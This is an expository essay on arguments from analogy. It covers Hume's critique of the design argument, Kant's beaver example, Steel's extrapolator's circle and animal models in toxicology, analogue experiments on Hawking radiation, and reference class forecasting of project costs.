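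Philo first replies, in Part II, that an inference gets weaker as the cases become less alike. Once we have seen blood circulate in some people, we don't doubt that it circulates in others. If we had seen it only in frogs and fish, we could strongly presume that it circulates in people, but we couldn't be certain. Those who inferred from animals that sap circulates in plants turned out to be wrong. Philo accepts that a house must have had a builder, because we have seen builders make houses. But he thinks the universe is so unlike a house that we can only guess that it had a similar cause.

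Cleanthes asks whether the fit between means and ends is so slight a resemblance. Stairs are plainly there for human legs to climb, and legs are plainly suited to climbing. He admits that the inference from legs to a designer is less certain than the one from stairs, but he thinks it is more than a guess.

Philo then restates the argument to bring out its causal premise. Hume has him say that order proves design only so far as we have found that order comes from design. Pieces of steel thrown together never arrange themselves into a watch, but ideas in a human mind do arrange themselves into the plan of one. Cleanthes therefore needs to claim that the world's order has the same kind of cause as a watch's.

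Philo objects that thought is only one of many causes we observe in nature, along with heat, attraction and a hundred others. We have seen it rearrange small parts of a world that already exists, but we can learn little from that about how a whole world begins. He says we can't learn how a person comes into being by watching a hair grow. For all we know in advance, matter may contain its own source of order. In terms of the earlier formula, Philo doubts that we know either m, the chance that the same cause is at work, or b, the chance of finding such order without it.

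Cleanthes replies that someone could raise the same objection to the Earth's motion by asking whether anyone has seen other earths move. Philo answers that we have, since the Moon and Venus turn and the planets go round the Sun. Astronomers had several comparable cases to learn from, but Cleanthes has none, because no one has observed the origin of another universe.

### The bungled worlds

In Part V Philo tries a different approach, accepting for the sake of argument that like effects prove like causes. He gets Cleanthes to agree that the more closely the designer's mind resembles ours, the better, and then lists what follows.

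The designer of the world need not be infinite, because the part of the world we know is not infinite, and a cause should be in proportion to its effect. He need not be free from mistakes either. Many people may work together to build a house or a ship, so several gods may have worked together to make the world. People are mortal and have children, so perhaps gods are and do too. Nobody has ever seen reason except in a human body, so perhaps the gods have eyes, noses and ears.

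Philo also imagines someone admiring a fine ship and assuming its carpenter was a genius. The carpenter turns out to be a dull man who copied others, in a trade improved by centuries of trial and error. Many worlds might likewise have been "botched and bungled" before this one. For all Cleanthes can tell, our world might be the first attempt of an infant god who abandoned it in shame, or the work of a senile one.

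Some of this looks like an inference from human faults to divine ones, but Philo doesn't believe its conclusion. He has already told Demea that he is arguing with Cleanthes "in his own way", and after the list he calls these strange ideas "Cleanthes's suppositions, not mine". His argument is a *reductio*, which means that he assumes an opponent's principle in order to show that it leads somewhere the opponent won't go:

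1. Suppose that resemblance between the world and human products is enough to show that its maker resembles human makers.
2. Human makers have bodies, make mistakes, work in groups and die.
3. Then we have as much reason to give the world's maker these features as to give him intelligence.
4. Cleanthes accepts the intelligence and rejects the rest.
5. So he needs some reason besides resemblance.

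Cleanthes disowns the suppositions but says they please him, because each still includes a designer. He is right about that, but it helps his case little. Philo allows that someone who follows this method may perhaps conjecture that the universe arose from "something like design", and denies that this person can establish anything else about the designer.

Cleanthes could have given a better answer by asking where each human limit comes from. People have noses and two sexes because of the kind of animal they are. A nose plays no part in making a watch, so Cleanthes can leave it out when he infers a watchmaker's intelligence. Hands are harder to leave out, because nobody has ever made a watch by thought alone. If he says the designer doesn't need hands, he has to explain how the designer turns a plan into a world without using them, and he has no experience of that.

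Learning by trial and error may come from the task, because anyone who has to build something complicated without knowing what will work must try things and see. This would apply to a god with limited knowledge as well as to a shipwright, but not to a god who already knew everything. Philo's comparison with ships therefore supports the idea of bungled worlds only if the designer began in ignorance, and we can't learn from ships whether he did. Similarly, people share the work on a large ship because each has limited strength and time, and we don't know whether the designer had such limits.

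The carpenter can build a good ship without understanding why its shape works, because he copies what earlier builders found out. He may repeat their mistakes for the same reason. A god could inherit faults in this way only if there were earlier gods to copy.

### Flaws in the work and flaws in the maker

Philo's argument from human makers differs from an argument from the state of the world, though the two are easy to confuse. In the first, Philo reasons from what shipwrights and architects are like to the conclusion that the world's maker is like them. The second starts from something wrong with the world and concludes that its maker lacked skill, power or good intentions. It uses evidence about the target itself, so it doesn't depend on the maker's being otherwise like us.

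Hume develops this argument in Part XI. Philo describes a house full of noise, darkness and draughts, where no room is comfortable. The architect may show that moving any one door or window would make things worse. We would blame him anyway, because with skill and good intentions he could have planned the whole house differently.

A similar dispute arises over the blind spot. If we blocked the hole in a human retina and changed nothing else, the nerve fibres could not reach the brain and the eye would be useless. But the octopus's eye is laid out so that it doesn't need the hole. A defender of the human layout could answer that it has benefits, since it places the light-sensitive cells next to a layer of tissue that supports them. To decide whether the blind spot is evidence of bad planning, we would need to know whether another layout could keep these benefits without the hole. We would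 also need some reason to think that anyone planned the eye. Natural selection modifies what is already there, so we would expect it to leave such faults even if there were no careless planner.

For Philo, how much the world's faults can prove depends on what a person already has reason to believe. Someone with solid reasons to believe that a good and powerful being made the world might be surprised by all the misery in it but could keep the belief, since there may be explanations that nobody can see. Someone who has no such belief and must judge from the world alone has no reason to adopt it.

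Two observers can learn the same thing from a bad house and still reach different beliefs about its architect, because they began with different odds. Suppose a careless architect designs a house as bad as Philo's half the time, and a skilled and well-meaning one does so 5 per cent of the time. Seeing the house then multiplies the odds of carelessness by 10. An observer who began with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the architect was skilled and well-meaning should now put them at 100 to 1. One who began with even odds should now think carelessness ten times as likely as skill.

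Philo draws one such conclusion in his own voice. He considers whether the first causes of the universe are perfectly good, perfectly malicious, divided between good and evil, or neither good nor evil. He argues that a mixture of happiness and misery can't prove perfect goodness or perfect malice, and that the laws of nature are too uniform to look like the result of a struggle between opposing powers. He calls the fourth possibility by far the most probable and concludes that the source of things is indifferent.

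Philo's conclusion that the world's causes are indifferent rests on how the world looks, not on the faults of shipwrights. It still fits awkwardly with his earlier caution, because he has no more experience of how indifferent causes make worlds than of how good ones do. Soon afterwards Cleanthes accuses him of having amused himself at the others' expense all along, so even this may not be Hume's settled view.

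### Kant's beavers

Philo shows that Cleanthes needs a rule for what to carry over. Kant offers one in the *Critique of Judgement*, with beavers as his example. We can compare whatever enables beavers to build with the reason that enables people to build houses. According to Kant, we may infer that beavers act on *representations* (inner states that stand for things) and that they aren't the mere machines Descartes thought they were, but we may not infer that they have reason.

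Kant applies the same rule to God. He thinks we can compare the cause of the world with a human understanding in order to think about it, but may not infer that the cause has an understanding like ours.

His reason is that an inference by analogy needs what he calls sameness of ground. Beavers and people are both living beings, and they act in similar ways as far as we can compare them from outside, so we have the same ground for crediting both with representations. The cause of the world shares no class with us except "thing in general". A cause beyond nature would also lack the senses on which our understanding depends.

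Sameness of ground has to mean more than belonging to the same class if it is to tell us which faults carry over. People and octopuses are both animals with eyes, but octopuses don't have our blind spot. Colour blur, however, does carry over from human eyes to cameras, even though cameras aren't living things. To predict which faults two things share, we have to choose the class by what produces the fault, for example "vertebrates" for the blind spot and "things that focus with a simple lens" for the blur.

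Kant partly allows for this. He says that beavers and people belong together *in respect of* the feature in question, but that God and people don't in respect of how they cause things. On this reading, his rule requires the same thing as the missing premise, and calling two things members of one class is a short way of saying that they share the relevant cause.

People use both representations and reason when they build, so Kant still has to explain why representations carry over to beavers and reason doesn't. He replies that reason distinguishes humans from other animals. But we need evidence about beavers to know this, and the buildings alone can't provide it.

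In the 1960s the Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson raised young beavers away from their parents and found that they could build dams without being taught. They would also pile material near a loudspeaker playing the sound of running water, even when there was no water to stop. A person who understood what a dam was for would not do this, so the experiment supports Kant's refusal to credit beavers with reason. It also makes his inference that beavers have representations look less secure, because a fairly simple response to a sound may explain part of the behavior he based it on.

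We now have better grounds than Kant had for the inference about beavers. Beavers are mammals, and they inherit eyes, ears and brains built on the same general plan as ours. The same kind of evidence lets us predict a blind spot in a newly discovered fish. We have nothing like it for a cause of the whole world, so Kant's verdict on the inference to such a cause stands. But Terra Polanco notes that in his lectures on logic, Kant considered analogy useful for extending what we learn from experience, provided we use it with care.

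### Merits need the same support

A rule against carrying faults over too easily must apply to merits as well. Cleanthes wanted to attribute human intelligence to the maker of the world but not human error, though the same human makers are the evidence for both. He needs to show that whatever produces intelligence in humans is also present in the maker of the world. Philo would need to show the same for error if he meant his bungling gods seriously.

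Kant describes how easily people go further than this. They find many things in nature that look like the work of an intelligent cause. It then seems natural to suppose one cause instead of several, and to give it unlimited intelligence, then unlimited power and perfect goodness. Each step makes the idea more complete, but Kant points out that people add these features arbitrarily, without further evidence.

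Philo also argues that we cannot tell whether the world is faultless, because we have seen no other. A peasant who heard the *Aeneid* but had never heard another poem could not say whether it was free from faults or how it ranked among poems. Even if the world were perfect, we could not tell whether its maker deserved the credit, just as we could not tell from the ship whether its carpenter did.

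The human eye has merits that are just as easy to carry over wrongly. It works in both bright sunlight and starlight, a range of brightness of well over a million to one. Most of that range comes from changes in the retina and in how the nervous system processes its signals. The pupil widens only from about 2 to 8 millimetres, which lets in about 16 times as much light. A camera has an adjustable opening much like our pupil, but copying the pupil alone would give it only that factor of 16.

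We also need support for saying that a target is *free* from a fault. *Kant and the Scope of Analogy in the Life Sciences* (van den Berg, 2018) includes an example from the eighteenth-century philosopher Johann August Eberhard. Air and water are both fluids, and people thought of water as inelastic, so the analogy suggests that air is inelastic too. But air springs back readily after we compress it. Water is hard to compress because its molecules are already packed closely together, whereas those of air are far apart.

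We also can't conclude that a fault is absent just because its usual cause is absent. A camera has no nerve fibres running through its sensor, so it can't have a blind spot for the same reason we do, but dust or a few dead pixels can still leave a gap in its picture. In the formula, setting m to 0 reduces the chance of the fault to b, and b may still be high.

Tired muscles won't cause mistakes in an unfamiliar mind that has no body, but it could still make mistakes because it has too little information or learned from someone who was wrong. Anyone who claims that it makes no mistakes has to rule out these causes too, and the fact that it isn't human doesn't rule them out.

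Kant's translator J. H. Bernard quotes Hume's argument in the *Enquiry* that once we discover one of a person's intentions, we can often infer others, because we know from experience which designs and inclinations go together in human nature. Hume denied that we can reason this way about a being that is less like anything else in the universe than the sun is like a wax candle.

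## How can a shared mechanism be shown when the target cannot be examined?

To infer that an unfamiliar thing has the same fault or merit as a familiar one, we need some reason to think that the same process is at work in both. The simplest way to find out is to examine both, but people often use an analogy because they can't examine the target. Toxicologists give suspected poisons to rats because they must not give them to people, and some physicists study flowing water because they can't experiment on a black hole. They have to find evidence of a shared mechanism without observing what they want to predict.

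### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel called this problem the *extrapolator's circle* in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. To check that mice are a good guide to how a chemical affects people, we seem to need to know how it affects people, and if we knew that, we wouldn't need the mice. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* applies Steel's ideas to research on large language models.

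Steel's solution, as Russo (2009) explains in *Comparative process tracing*, is to break the process into stages and compare the two species only at the stages where they are most likely to differ. We can often learn how one stage works in people without knowing the final outcome.

Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison from moulds that grow on peanuts and maize. It causes liver cancer in rats, but mice largely resist it. The process in rats runs roughly as follows:

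1. The gut absorbs the poison, and the blood carries it to the liver.
2. Enzymes in the liver turn it into a highly reactive form.
3. Other enzymes neutralise some of this reactive form.
4. What remains binds to the DNA of liver cells and damages it.
5. Some of the damaged cells grow into tumours.

Mice differ from rats mainly at stage 3, because mouse livers neutralise the reactive form much faster. To find out which animal is the better guide to people, researchers can therefore test that stage in a sample of human liver tissue. Human liver neutralises the reactive form slowly, so the rat is the better guide.

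Evidence about a late stage can also make it unnecessary to check the earlier ones. If researchers find aflatoxin bound to the DNA in human liver cells, the poison must have got through the first three stages, however much those stages differ between rats and people.

According to Steel, such a comparison supports the conclusion that aflatoxin causes cancer in people if it causes cancer in rats, no part of the process lowers the risk, and the same process runs unblocked in at least some people. The comparison doesn't show how many people will get cancer. Russo adds that it doesn't fully identify the human mechanism either, because different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of risk. The exact mechanism matters to someone designing a drug to block one of the stages, but a government can decide whether to ban mouldy peanuts without knowing it.

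Sometimes people can avoid the circle by building the target to match the source, though a toxicologist can't do this because the human liver can't be redesigned to match a rat's. In 1993 and 1994, when the United States government was preparing to auction broadcasting licences, researchers tested several sets of rules on volunteers in laboratories. The government adopted one of these sets, and the real auction went as the researchers expected. The designers still had to assume that companies with a great deal of money at stake would bid much as the volunteers had, but they could make sure that the rules were the same.

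### Doubts about animal models

LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, distinguish between using animal experiments to suggest hypotheses about people and using them to test those hypotheses. They accept the first use and doubt the second.

One of their reasons is that organs with the same job may do it in different ways. Air sacs help move air through a bird's lungs in one direction, while a mammal draws air in and pushes it out again, but both kinds of lung supply the blood with oxygen. Rats, pigs and people all get rid of phenol by attaching another substance to it so that it dissolves more easily in water. People attach sulphate to about 80 per cent of it and glucuronic acid to about 12 per cent, rats attach them to about 45 and 40 per cent, and pigs attach glucuronic acid to about 95 per cent. A scientist who had studied only pigs could reasonably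 have guessed, wrongly, that people also rely mainly on glucuronic acid.

Even when two species share most of a mechanism, a part they don't share can be a critical difference if it changes how the shared parts work.

Defenders of rat tests pointed out that all of the roughly thirty substances then known to cause cancer in people also caused it in rats at high doses. LaFollette and Shanks reply that in one set of tests, rats also got cancer from 19 out of 20 substances that probably don't cause it in people. If 10 out of 100 new chemicals cause cancer in people, then on these figures rats would get cancer from all 10 and from about 86 of the other 90. A positive test would therefore raise the chance that a chemical causes cancer in people only from 10 per cent to about 10.5 per cent. Twenty substances is a small sample, so the tests may be better than this, but the example shows why we need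 to know how often rats get cancer from substances that don't cause it in people, as well as from those that do.

LaFollette and Shanks describe a version of this circle. They argue that we can be sure there are no important causal differences between animals and humans only after tests on humans, and that by then we would probably know most of what we were supposed to learn from the animal.

The word "most" means the animal can still be useful. Aflatoxin can damage DNA in a sample of human tissue within hours, but a tumour may take decades to grow in a person. Rats get tumours much sooner, so we can observe the last stage in them. We still have to assume that damaged liver cells turn into tumours in people as they do in rats. This is a much smaller assumption than assuming the whole process is the same, and what we know about other cancers supports it.

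Steel's method therefore works best when researchers already know the stages of a process. It helps little with a new chemical whose action nobody understands, and for such chemicals the doubts are justified. The disagreement continues. Green (2024), in *Animal Models of Human Disease*, describes persistent difficulties in applying results from animals to patients, and the resulting debates about the future of animal models.

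### Hawking radiation

A toxicologist can at least obtain a sample of human liver, but nobody can sample a black hole, a region where gravity is so strong that not even light can escape. The boundary of this region is its *horizon*.

In the 1970s Stephen Hawking combined quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity and calculated that black holes should glow faintly, as warm objects do. In a common but imprecise picture of this, pairs of particles continually appear and disappear in empty space. If a pair appears close to the black hole's horizon, one particle may fall in while the other escapes, and the escaping particles make up the glow.

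The temperature of the radiation is inversely proportional to the black hole's mass, so heavier black holes are colder. For a black hole as heavy as the Sun, it is about 0.00000006 degrees above absolute zero. The microwave radiation that fills space is about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, more than 40 million times hotter, so it would hide the black hole's radiation.

There is also a reason to doubt Hawking's calculation, called the *trans-Planckian problem*. Gravity stretches light waves as they move away from the horizon, and it stretches later waves more. For a black hole as heavy as the Sun, the stretching grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 20 millionths of a second. A typical wave in the radiation should reach us with a length of about 50 kilometres. If it left only two thousandths of a second after the black hole formed, it must have started out shorter than the Planck length,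 about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Physicists expect their present theories to fail at such lengths, so the calculation relies on those theories where they may not hold.

### Unruh's fluid analogue

In 1981 the physicist William Unruh proposed studying the same effect in a fluid. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second. If a river sped up towards a waterfall until it flowed faster than that, sound made beyond the point where the flow reached the speed of sound could not travel back upstream. That point is a horizon for sound, and physicists call such a system a *dumb hole*, because "dumb" can mean silent.

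Unruh showed that sound in a suitably flowing fluid obeys equations of the same form as those Hawking used. He repeated Hawking's calculation for the fluid and predicted that its horizon would give off faint sound with the same spread of energies as heat.

| Black hole | Fluid |
|---|---|
| Light | Sound |
| Curved space and time | The moving fluid |
| Horizon, from which light can't escape | Line where the flow reaches the speed of sound |
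| Temperature depends on gravity at the horizon | Temperature depends on how sharply the flow speeds up there |
| Theory may fail near the Planck length | Theory fails near the distance between molecules |

The last row shows why the analogy is useful. The calculation for the fluid also leads back to waves that are too short for the theory to describe, because a fluid isn't continuous at the scale of its molecules. But physicists know far more about molecules than about space at the Planck length, and they can test experimentally whether the effect survives.

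The sound would be very faint. If the flow speeds up by one metre per second over each millimetre, its predicted temperature is about a billionth of a degree above absolute zero.

### What the experiments measured

In 2011 Silke Weinfurtner and colleagues reported an experiment with waves on the surface of flowing water. They reproduced the reverse of a black hole, a region that waves can't enter, and relied on the fact that the relevant laws work the same way forwards and backwards in time. They found the pattern the theory predicts for heat. But they generated the incoming waves themselves, so they tested how a horizon changes such waves and did not see radiation appear spontaneously.

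Unruh argued in 2011 that a test with ordinary waves can still tell us about the quantum effect. Nappo and Cangiotti (2022), in *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, explain his reasoning. A horizon acts as an amplifier, and quantum theory doesn't allow an amplifier to strengthen a signal without adding some noise from a second input. If the amplifier multiplies the signal by A and the second input by B, then

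A² − B² = 1.

For example, an amplifier that doubles the signal has A = 2, so B² = 3. Someone who measures the amplification with ordinary waves can therefore calculate how much quantum noise should come out, as long as quantum theory applies to the system.

In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported spontaneous Hawking radiation in a Bose–Einstein condensate, a cloud of atoms so cold that they behave as a single quantum system and flow like a fluid. His evidence was indirect: he measured *entanglement*, a quantum connection between the partners in each pair, which are on opposite sides of the horizon. Nobody could do this with a black hole, because one partner would be inside it. Other physicists questioned his result. Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues wrote in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2019) that nobody had yet given an uncontested and repeated demonstration of the full effect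 in any such system.

### Can the fluid confirm anything about black holes?

In 2017 Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argued that such a demonstration, if someone provided it, could be evidence about black holes as well as fluids.

With Stephan Hartmann, they later compared such experiments with ordinary ones that also use a stand-in. In 2016, for example, researchers squeezed small samples of iron between diamonds and heated them with lasers to learn how well iron conducts heat in the Earth's core. We accept the result without having visited the core because the samples were iron at the core's temperature and pressure. A cloud of cold atoms is made of different material from a black hole, so the experimenters need another reason to treat the cloud as a guide to the black hole.

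Their reason is *universality*, which means that an effect doesn't depend on what a system is made of at small scales. For example, some magnets lose their magnetism following the same numerical pattern as certain changes in fluids, although atoms in the magnets interact quite differently from those in the fluids. In 2005 Unruh and Ralf Schützhold gave theoretical reasons to think that Hawking radiation is universal in this sense. They showed that the details at the smallest scales hardly affect it if several conditions hold, including that the shortest waves start out with the lowest energy they can have.

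Dardashti and colleagues put the argument in terms of four statements:

- X: physics at the smallest scales doesn't significantly affect Hawking radiation.
- M: Hawking's model is accurate for black holes.
- A: the matching model is accurate for the fluid.
- E: experimenters detect the radiation in the fluid.

If X is true, both M and A are more probable, and if A is true, E is more probable. Detecting the radiation therefore makes A more probable, which makes X and, in turn, M more probable. Without X, the experiment would provide no evidence about black holes, even though the two sets of equations have the same form.

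We can calculate P(M), the probability of M, by replacing m with the probability of X in the earlier formula for a shared mechanism. Suppose X starts with a probability of 0.6, and M has a probability of 0.9 if X is true and 0.1 if it is false. Then P(M) starts at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. If each successful experiment is 1.9 times as likely when X is true as when it is false, one success raises the odds on X from 1.5 to 2.85. The probability of X therefore rises to 0.74, and P(M) rises to 0.69.

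| Successful experiments on different kinds of system | Probability of X | Probability of M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.90 |

More experiments can bring the probability of X as close to 1 as we like, but the probability of M can never rise above 0.9. Dardashti and colleagues call this *saturation*. In their own examples, when the probability of X starts above 0.5, the probability of M levels off after three or four successes. They conclude that even a very wide range of such experiments would not settle whether black holes radiate.

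They also prove that, under their assumptions, we learn more about black holes from a fluid whose physics we are less sure of, because a success there is more surprising. Nappo and Cangiotti reject this as advice to experimenters, because someone who doesn't understand a fluid can't tell whether a signal from it is Hawking radiation or something else. The theorem assumes that the evidence means the same thing in each system, but in practice researchers have to establish that first.

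### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Karen Crowther, Niels Linnemann and Christian Wüthrich object in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* that the argument begs the question. They distinguish the claim that anything Hawking's model correctly describes will radiate from the claim that real black holes radiate. Experiments on fluids can support the first claim, but to reach the second we also need to know that the model correctly describes black holes, which is what physicists hoped to find out.

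They accept that the argument from probabilities assumes less, because it doesn't start by assuming that M is true. But it does assume that X makes M more probable, and they think this assumption needs support. Otherwise, they complain, we could become more and more certain about black holes "without ever looking at a black hole".

They compare this with a dispute about consciousness. Some philosophers think anything with the right functional organisation is conscious, so the population of China as a whole would be conscious if its people were organised to work like a brain. Others think functional organisation isn't enough. Observing thousands of conscious humans can't settle this, because both sides already expect humans to be conscious.

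The objection is partly right. Once we accept X as a claim about black holes, it clearly supports M, because the trans-Planckian problem is one of the main reasons to doubt Hawking's calculation. But X covers two claims, one about fluids and one about black holes, and the experiments test only the first. Suppose we think there is only a 20 per cent chance that the two claims must be either both true or both false, and that otherwise they are independent. The first successful experiment would then raise P(M) by only a fifth as much, from 0.58 to about 0.60. Further experiments on fluids wouldn't change the 20 per cent.

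Theory might raise the probability of X, but its support is conditional. Nappo and Cangiotti point out that Unruh and Schützhold called it an open question whether their conditions hold for black holes. Crowther and colleagues add that one of the conditions requires a particular state of motion to be physically special at the smallest scales, and that other experiments have made this unlikely. So it is hard to justify starting with a probability above 0.5, as Dardashti and colleagues do.

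Nappo and Cangiotti still think that the experiments give black-hole radiation limited support. They argue that Galileo had good evidence for mountains on the Moon, even though he also begged the question, because he had no independent proof that light behaves there as it does on Earth. They think an inductive argument may assume that nature is fairly uniform if there is no particular reason to doubt it. They quote Unruh's remark that something could make gravity behave differently from the fluids, but "it is hard to imagine what that something could be".

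Galileo's evidence was better in one important respect, because he saw the uneven line of shadow on the Moon itself and reasoned back to its cause. Nobody has seen the radiation from a black hole, so physicists have to reason forward from the cause to the effect. Nappo and Cangiotti acknowledge this difference. Physicists also have no established theory of gravity at the smallest scales, so their inability to imagine what might go wrong is not very reassuring. The experiments can reasonably make someone a little more confident that black holes radiate, but how much more depends mainly on what that person already believes about gravity.

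### Indirect evidence for a shared mechanism

Showing that the source and the target obey the same laws supports the claim that they share a mechanism. Light from distant galaxies contains the same pattern of lines that hydrogen produces in a laboratory, with every wavelength stretched by the same factor. This is strong evidence that atoms there work as they do here. Such evidence is weaker under conditions in which nobody has tested the laws. Physicists have thoroughly tested Einstein's theory of gravity, and quantum theory where gravity is weak, but they have little evidence about how the two combine near a black hole's horizon.

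Similar equations are also less useful when they match something observable in the source with something unobservable in the target. In 2005 researchers in Paris found that an oil droplet bouncing on a vibrating bath can move across the surface, guided by the waves it makes. Louis de Broglie had proposed in the 1920s that a wave guides each quantum particle in a similar way. Evans and Thébault (2020), in *What can bouncing oil droplets tell us about quantum mechanics?*, argue that the droplet can only illustrate how this could happen, not confirm that it does.

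How well common descent supports a shared mechanism depends on how quickly that mechanism tends to change. Common descent is good evidence for features that have changed little, such as the basic layout of the vertebrate eye, but much weaker evidence for the enzymes that break down foreign chemicals, which can differ greatly between close relatives. LaFollette and Shanks report that tests of whether chemicals cause cancer gave the same result in rats and mice for only 70 per cent of the chemicals tested. The drug thalidomide, which caused severe deformities in human babies, had little such effect in rats and mice, though some kinds of monkey were sensitive to it.

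**Agreement among unlike sources.** If very different sources all show the same effect, it probably doesn't depend on the features in which they differ. A drug that works in mice, dogs and monkeys is more likely to work in people than one that works in three strains of mice. But the sources may all differ from the target in the same way. Ten strains of mice that resist aflatoxin would all give the same result, and it would mislead us about people. Water, cold atoms and light in glass are very different systems, but gravity doesn't create the horizon in any of them, so their agreement can't show whether gravity makes a difference.

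A long record of successful predictions can have the same weakness. LaFollette and Shanks imagine that most of the substances known to cause cancer in both rats and people belong to a single chemical family. Rats would then have proved a good guide to that family, but we would still not know how good a guide they are to other chemicals.

The strongest indirect evidence usually comes from traces left by the target itself. In parts of Africa and Asia where people eat a lot of mouldy grain and nuts, many liver tumours have the same small change at one point in the TP53 gene. Aflatoxin, a poison made by the mould, can produce this change in human cells in the laboratory, and the change is much rarer in liver tumours from places with little aflatoxin. Researchers found this pattern without giving anyone aflatoxin, and it is hard to explain unless the poison damages DNA in people too.

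Hawking radiation might also be detectable from a black hole that was small enough. One with the mass of a mountain, about a trillion kilograms, should have a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees. As it radiated, it would lose mass and become hotter, until it ended in a burst of gamma rays. Astronomers have used the Fermi space telescope to look for bursts from small black holes that may have formed in the early universe. If they found one, they would have evidence of Hawking radiation from a real black hole. Finding none would not show that Hawking was wrong, because the universe may contain no black holes that small.

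## When do past cases help to forecast something new?

Forecasters often have a list of similar cases that have already ended, though they can't look for traces of a future event as researchers look for traces of aflatoxin in tumours. A forecast from such a list is an analogy with many sources instead of one. It can be accurate even if nobody understands the process that produced the past outcomes, as long as that process still operates.

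### The inside view and the outside view

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes a team, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that was writing a new course for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how long they thought the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. He recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He could think of no reason this team would do better. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

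The expert knew about the other teams when he made his first estimate, but he hadn't used what he knew. He had taken the *inside view*, forecasting from the plan and the details of the case. The *outside view* starts from the record of a *reference class*, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable. Kahneman and Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that people tend to see each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes their plans too optimistic.

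### What will the railway cost?

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster collects past projects of the same kind, works out how far each one overran its budget, and places the new project in the distribution of those overruns.

Flyvbjerg's records show average cost overruns of about 45 per cent for rail, 34 per cent for bridges and tunnels and 20 per cent for roads, after adjusting for inflation. Estimates had not improved in 70 years. In 2004 the British government began requiring planners to add an "uplift" to their estimates. The size of the uplift depends on the type of project and on how much risk of going over budget they will accept. For a first estimate of £100 million, the budgets would be as follows.

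| Accepted chance of going over budget | Road | Rail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | £115 million | £140 million |
| 20% | £132 million | £157 million |
| 10% | £145 million | £168 million |

A government that pays for many projects can accept a 50 per cent risk of a cost overrun on each, because savings on one may cover overruns on another. A city building a single railway with no spare money should choose a lower risk.

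The engineering firm Arup used these figures in 2004 to review the plans for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup calculated that the promoters would need £255 million × 1.57, or about £400 million, to be 80 per cent sure of staying within budget.

The city later built a different version of the scheme. According to Flyvbjerg and Budzier's *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), its planners chose standard civil engineering as the tram's reference class in 2005. In the study they relied on, that category contained only three projects, all of them roads. It gave a starting uplift of 44 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the category that included trams. The planners then cut the 44 to 24 per cent because they were making progress in managing 237 risks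 they had identified. By 2007 they had dropped the separate allowance for optimism and set aside 15 per cent of the construction cost, which they believed made them 90 per cent sure of staying within budget. Based on the government's rail record, that level of certainty required about 70 per cent. The tram went over budget by 52 per cent in real terms.

The planners had also looked at seven light-rail schemes, in cities such as Dublin, Nottingham and Manchester, and found no overrun above 25 per cent. Seven cases give little evidence of how often rare, expensive failures happen, even though these schemes look like the closest matches for a tram in Edinburgh. If one rail project in five overruns by more than 57 per cent, there is about a 21 per cent chance that none of seven projects picked at random will do so. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that light rail has much the same pattern of overruns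 as other rail, so they recommend using the larger class.

Flyvbjerg helped to produce the government's uplifts, so he was not a neutral judge of a project that had avoided them. One tram project also can't show that the method works in general. But an overrun of 52 per cent was not unusual for a railway, since half of rail projects overrun by more than 40 per cent and one in five by more than 57 per cent.

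### Drawing from the same barrel

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky explains why we can trust a forecast based on past cases, using the example of a student who says she will finish an essay eight days before the deadline. She had planned to finish her last three essays nine or ten days early, but finished them one or two days early. We can safely predict that she will finish this one about a day early, even if she explains why this time is different. Yudkowsky compares the prediction to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. We don't know exactly what goes on in her head, but we suspect it is much the same each time.

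The outside view rests on an unstated causal assumption that the process behind the past cases is still at work. In the formula for a shared mechanism, m is the chance that this is true, and q is the chance of the outcome if it is. The record of past cases supplies q. A forecaster who takes the forecast directly from that record has set m to 1.

Flyvbjerg attributes cost overruns to planners who are honestly too optimistic and to promoters who deliberately understate costs as they compete for public money. Neither cause depends on whether the project is a metro or a high-speed line, which is a good reason to put both types of project in one class. If governments began to fine promoters for low estimates, as Flyvbjerg would like, forecasts based on past projects would overstate future overruns.

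Using a forecast can also change the process it predicts. A promoter who knows that officials will add 57 per cent to an estimate can cut it from £100 million to £64 million, so that the final figure is still about £100 million. Flyvbjerg worries about the opposite problem, that builders will spend a generous reserve just because it is available.

He also accepts that the record can't be used to predict an outcome more extreme than anything in it, and that a suitable class of past cases is hard to find for an unfamiliar technology. But he argues that most projects are new only to the people planning them. For example, a city may be building its first metro, but engineers have built many elsewhere.

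### Structured analogies

Forecasters sometimes have only a few loosely similar cases and no statistics about them. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested a way of using such cases to predict what people would decide in a conflict. Experts read about a new conflict and listed as many similar ones as they could remember. They rated how similar each was to the new conflict and matched its outcome to one of the possible decisions. An administrator, not the expert, then turned these answers into a forecast.

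If an administrator turns the expert's cases into a forecast, it is harder for the expert to recall a case and then explain it away. But the administrator still needs a rule. Suppose an expert on a pay dispute recalls one case that ended in a deal, with a similarity of 8 out of 10, and two that ended in strikes, with similarities of 5 and 4. If the administrator follows the closest case, the forecast is a deal. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, describes weighting the cases by similarity as the usual practice. Under that rule the forecast is a strike, because the two strikes total 9 and the deal has 8.

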